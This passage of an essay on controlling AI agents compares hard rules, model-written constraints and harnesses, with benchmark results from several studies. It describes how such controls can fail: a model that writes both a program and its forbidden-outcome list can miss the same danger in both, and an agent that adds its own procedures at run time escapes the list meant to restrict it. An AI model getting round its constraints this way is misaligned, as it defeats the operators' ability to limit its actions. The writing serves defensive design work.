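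Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions, as they were for DTGolog. Agent-C has rules such as "after opening a file, close it". If the model ends the session with the file open, the system can record an error but cannot make the model close it.

### When a model writes the constraints

Writing rules takes time, so designers have also started using language models to write them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of the agent and a few examples. The rules caught 87% of risky code in new cases and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards, while the hand-written rules had caught all of them. Today's models would very likely do better than o1, though nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

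*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) has models write entire harnesses for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. Alone, the weaker model averaged 49% on four benchmarks. With the best harness, it beat the larger GPT-5.4 on all four. The gains were largest on tasks where the model writing the harness could turn its reasoning into fixed steps. On other tasks, a harness based on human designs still did better. A coding agent also wrote the controllers in the telephone experiment, each 300 to 1,250 lines long.

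If a checker establishes that no completion of a program deletes the database, that holds whether Claude or a person wrote the program. But someone has to specify what to check, and a model that writes both the program and the list of forbidden outcomes may miss the same danger in both. The program will then pass the check despite that danger. The harness experiment also selected for accuracy, so its results don't show whether the harnesses rule out anything dangerous.

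A model can write the disk agent's three procedures before the agent runs, and once an engineer has read them, they restrict the agent like any others. But if the agent can add a fourth procedure while it is running, the list no longer restricts it, because writing a procedure and then choosing it amounts to writing a command.

### How much structure capable models need

Developers of coding agents mostly avoid fixed workflows. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of source code, found that OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and several others use a plain loop in which the model thinks, calls a tool and reads the result. Agentless always locates a bug first and then repairs it. This fixed order is a disadvantage when the attempted repair reveals that the bug is somewhere else.

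There is also evidence that stronger models need less of this help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines whether a model without a harness can learn to match another model that has one. Models of the same size stayed behind, but larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. In the telephone experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111 of the 114 tasks alone and 113 with the controller. For a model that good, the controller's main benefit was lower cost, since it reduced model calls from 17 per conversation to 0.6.

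In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found evidence against the expectation that better models depend less on structure. Five models answered research questions with a plain loop, with a plan followed by its execution, and with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most from structure, up to 28 percentage points once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst of these harnesses differed by only 4 to 6 points.

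I would not lean heavily on the 28 points.

The plain loop had a different web tool from the other two. All five models ran with reasoning mode off, which makes a separate planning step more valuable than in normal use, and newer models have since replaced them.

These comparisons measure how many tasks an agent completes, but a designer also wants fixed structure to limit what the agent can do. An agent that solves 111 of 114 tasks in a plain loop could still do anything its tools permit on the next one. Agent-C's results suggest that a designer can get both, because the model decided how to do the work while hard rules covered particular tool calls. The disk agent could follow the same pattern. The model would write any commands it needed to find out what is filling the disk, under an account that can only read files and has no network access. To delete or compress anything, it would still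 have to pick one of the three procedures.
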